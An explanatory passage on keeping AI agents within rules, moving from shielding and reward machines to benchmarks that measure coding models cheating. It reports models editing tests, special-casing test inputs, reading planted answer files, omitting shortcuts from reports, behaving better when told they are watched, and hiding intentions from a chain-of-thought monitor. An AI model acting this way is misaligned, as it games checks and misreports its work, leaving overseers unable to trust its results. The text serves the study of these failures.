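Here cₜ is the cost at step t, and γ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. The formula bounds an average, so it isn't an invariant. If each misdirected refund has a cost of 1, then without discounting, a threshold of 0.01 allows one misdirected refund in every 100 conversations, or 100 in a single conversation out of 10,000. With γ = 0.95, a violation at step 50 counts 8% as much as one at the start.

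The guarantee also depends on measuring the cost correctly. If the shop detects only a tenth of misdirected refunds, an agent with a measured cost of 0.01 may have a true cost of 0.1.

Average limits suit some requirements, such as the cost of postage across all returns, but other requirements must hold in each case. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. If its average consumption just equals the battery's capacity, the car could run out of power on half its trips. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter version, in which the total cost must stay within the limit with probability 1. If the limit is zero and every violation has a positive cost, this amounts to an invariant in the modelled environment. No number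 of sampled conversations can confirm a probability of exactly 1, so establishing it requires either a proof or a mechanism that blocks violations.

Shielding adds such a block during learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) automatically build a program called a shield from a specification in temporal logic. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each decision, or it can check each action the agent chooses and replace only those that would violate the specification. For an order with $80 paid and $50 refunded, the first kind of shield would offer refunds of up to $30.

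Some shields have to intervene well before a rule would be broken. A car that must never hit a wall, for example, has to brake while it still has room to stop. The shield therefore uses a model of the environment to compute which states still leave a safe way to continue, and allows only actions that lead to those states. This is the same idea as strengthening b ≥ 0 to 0 ≤ h ≤ b for the bank account with card payments.

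If the model of the environment includes everything relevant that can happen, a correct shield guarantees that the agent never violates the specification, even early in training when it behaves almost randomly. The shield doesn't guarantee that the agent learns to follow the rule by itself. If the shield replaces every bad refund before it has any effect, the agent may keep proposing bad refunds, so the shop should leave the shield on after training. A shield built from rule 2 would also allow the store credit, just as the refund tool's check did.

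Reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, let a developer reward an agent for doing things in the right order. A reward machine is a finite automaton like the one for rule 1, except that it also gives a reward with each transition. For the refund agent, it might look like this:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | auth | Cleared | 0 |
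| Start | lookup | Broken | −5 |
| Cleared | refund | Unconfirmed | 0 |
| Unconfirmed | confirm | Cleared | 1 |

The learner receives the machine's state along with the state of the environment, so it can learn that a refund is worth more after authentication. In small problems where the agent can try every action in every state many times, standard algorithms find the best policy for this reward. But the machine doesn't prohibit anything, and it depends on the program recognising each event correctly.

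The policy that earns the most reward may also be absurd. In this machine, the agent earns 1 for every confirmed refund and then returns to Cleared, where it can earn another. It could split a $30 refund into 30 refunds of $1 and send 30 confirmations, for a reward of 30 instead of 1. This breaks none of rules 1 to 4. If the developer notices the problem, she can fix it by making the machine move to a final state after the first confirmation.

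### Passing tests without meeting the specification

Much of the evidence about current models comes from programming, where researchers can compare a written specification with the tests meant to check it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains tasks in which the two conflict. For example, the task asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test requires it to reject 7. The instructions tell the model to follow the specification and not to change the tests, so a program that follows the specification fails, and any pass means the model broke the instructions.

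ImpossibleBench uses tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which draws on real software projects with many files. It alters the tests to contradict the task's written specification, so a model can pass only by violating the specification. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that treated the tested input as a special case.

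Cheating rates varied widely with the conditions. On LiveCodeBench tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions but 1% when the instructions told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the SWE-bench version, giving the model a way to hand the task to a person reduced the rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks.

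Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, repeated the LiveCodeBench experiment with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), compared with 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and ran it on the same 60 tasks each time:

| Added sentence | Impossible tasks passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
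| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Don't write special cases for the tests | 1 |

Sonnet solved as many of the original tasks as before. Recording can therefore change behaviour without any training, provided the model's instructions mention it. The study is small and has a single author at a small company. A model that responds to a sentence about recording today may also stop responding to it after further training.

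Zhong and colleagues suggested that models may be more likely to cheat after honest attempts fail. Ghosh found little sign of this. In 16 of 55 cases, the model wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the model disclosed the special case in all 55. Sonnet and Opus did not mention it unprompted in any of 52 cases. A developer can find out about special cases by asking, but penalising the admissions in training could teach the model to leave them out.

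Impossible tasks can't always show whether a model meant to cheat, because it may reasonably conclude that the test contains a typing error and that the user wants the program to pass anyway. Phan and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety, therefore built CheatBench from tasks that look possible and make clear that the agent should do its own work. In one, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and a file with the coordinates is elsewhere on the computer. The agent is counted as cheating if it reads the file, but not if it only finds a clue to it.

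Across ten categories, the overall score ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%. One category measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion, so the overall score isn't purely a rate of cheating. Despite having the lowest overall score, Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematical research tasks, though in none of the tasks in five other categories. Phan and colleagues planted all the opportunities to cheat, so these figures don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where there may be fewer opportunities. They caution that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

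Instructions helped less reliably in these newer benchmarks. In CheatBench, reminders not to cheat often reduced cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when given one of them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as overlaps between training and test data. Cheating rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt that stressed valid methods reduced the rates by only about six percentage points on average. The large effects that Ghosh measured may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

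In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between passing tests and meeting a specification, without having to identify cheating. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, such as the separate commands of a database. A second, hidden set of tests combined the same features. The specification covered every combination, so a correct program would pass both sets.

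Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but often did much worse on the hidden ones. For the coding agent Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More rounds of improvement against the visible tests didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

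Zhao and colleagues are too broad in calling the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent gets a high score without doing the intended work. One agent did produce a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, but an honest programmer can also write features that work separately and fail together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as cheating. In both cases, a developer who relies on the visible tests will overestimate how well the program works.

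### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same standard setup.

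| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three rows cover the same attempts by the same model, and METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve those tasks honestly, or overestimate it if METR missed some of the cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR used other evidence, including scores that OpenAI had shared, to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

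### Keeping some checks out of training

A check remains useful as evidence if training doesn't select for passing it. The hidden tests in SpecBench revealed problems because the agents could optimise their programs only against the visible tests.

Developers face the same choice about a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Ghosh recounts an earlier experiment on programming tasks in which a monitor that read the chain of thought caught 95% of two systematic kinds of cheating, while one that saw only the actions and outputs caught 60%. But when researchers trained the model too hard against the chain-of-thought monitor, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

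OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, sets out guidelines for training its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that automated graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment but never see the chain of thought. Training then uses the check on actions but not the check on reasoning. The guidelines don't show what happens in every training run, although METR had already praised OpenAI in June for not training against the chain of thought. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

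Holding a check out of training doesn't protect it completely. The same weights produce the reasoning and the actions, so a penalty on actions can change the reasoning too. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. One sign is that better models can do more without writing any reasoning down. Developers can also weaken a held-out check by repeatedly changing the training until the check finds nothing. This selects for models that pass the check, though more slowly than an algorithm would.

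Holding out a check also has a drawback, because a developer who uses it to find a problem can't simply train the model to pass it. She can instead look for the cause, such as training tasks that reward cheating, and remove it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help her find the cause.

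For the refund agent, the shop can enforce rules 2 and 3 in code, where training can't weaken them, and train the agent on a judge's verdicts about misleading replies. It should also keep a separate measure out of training, such as a survey of what customers expect. If the judge flags 5% of replies before training and 1% afterward, but 8% of surveyed customers expect the wrong delivery date both before and after, the agent has learned to avoid being flagged while misleading customers as often as before.
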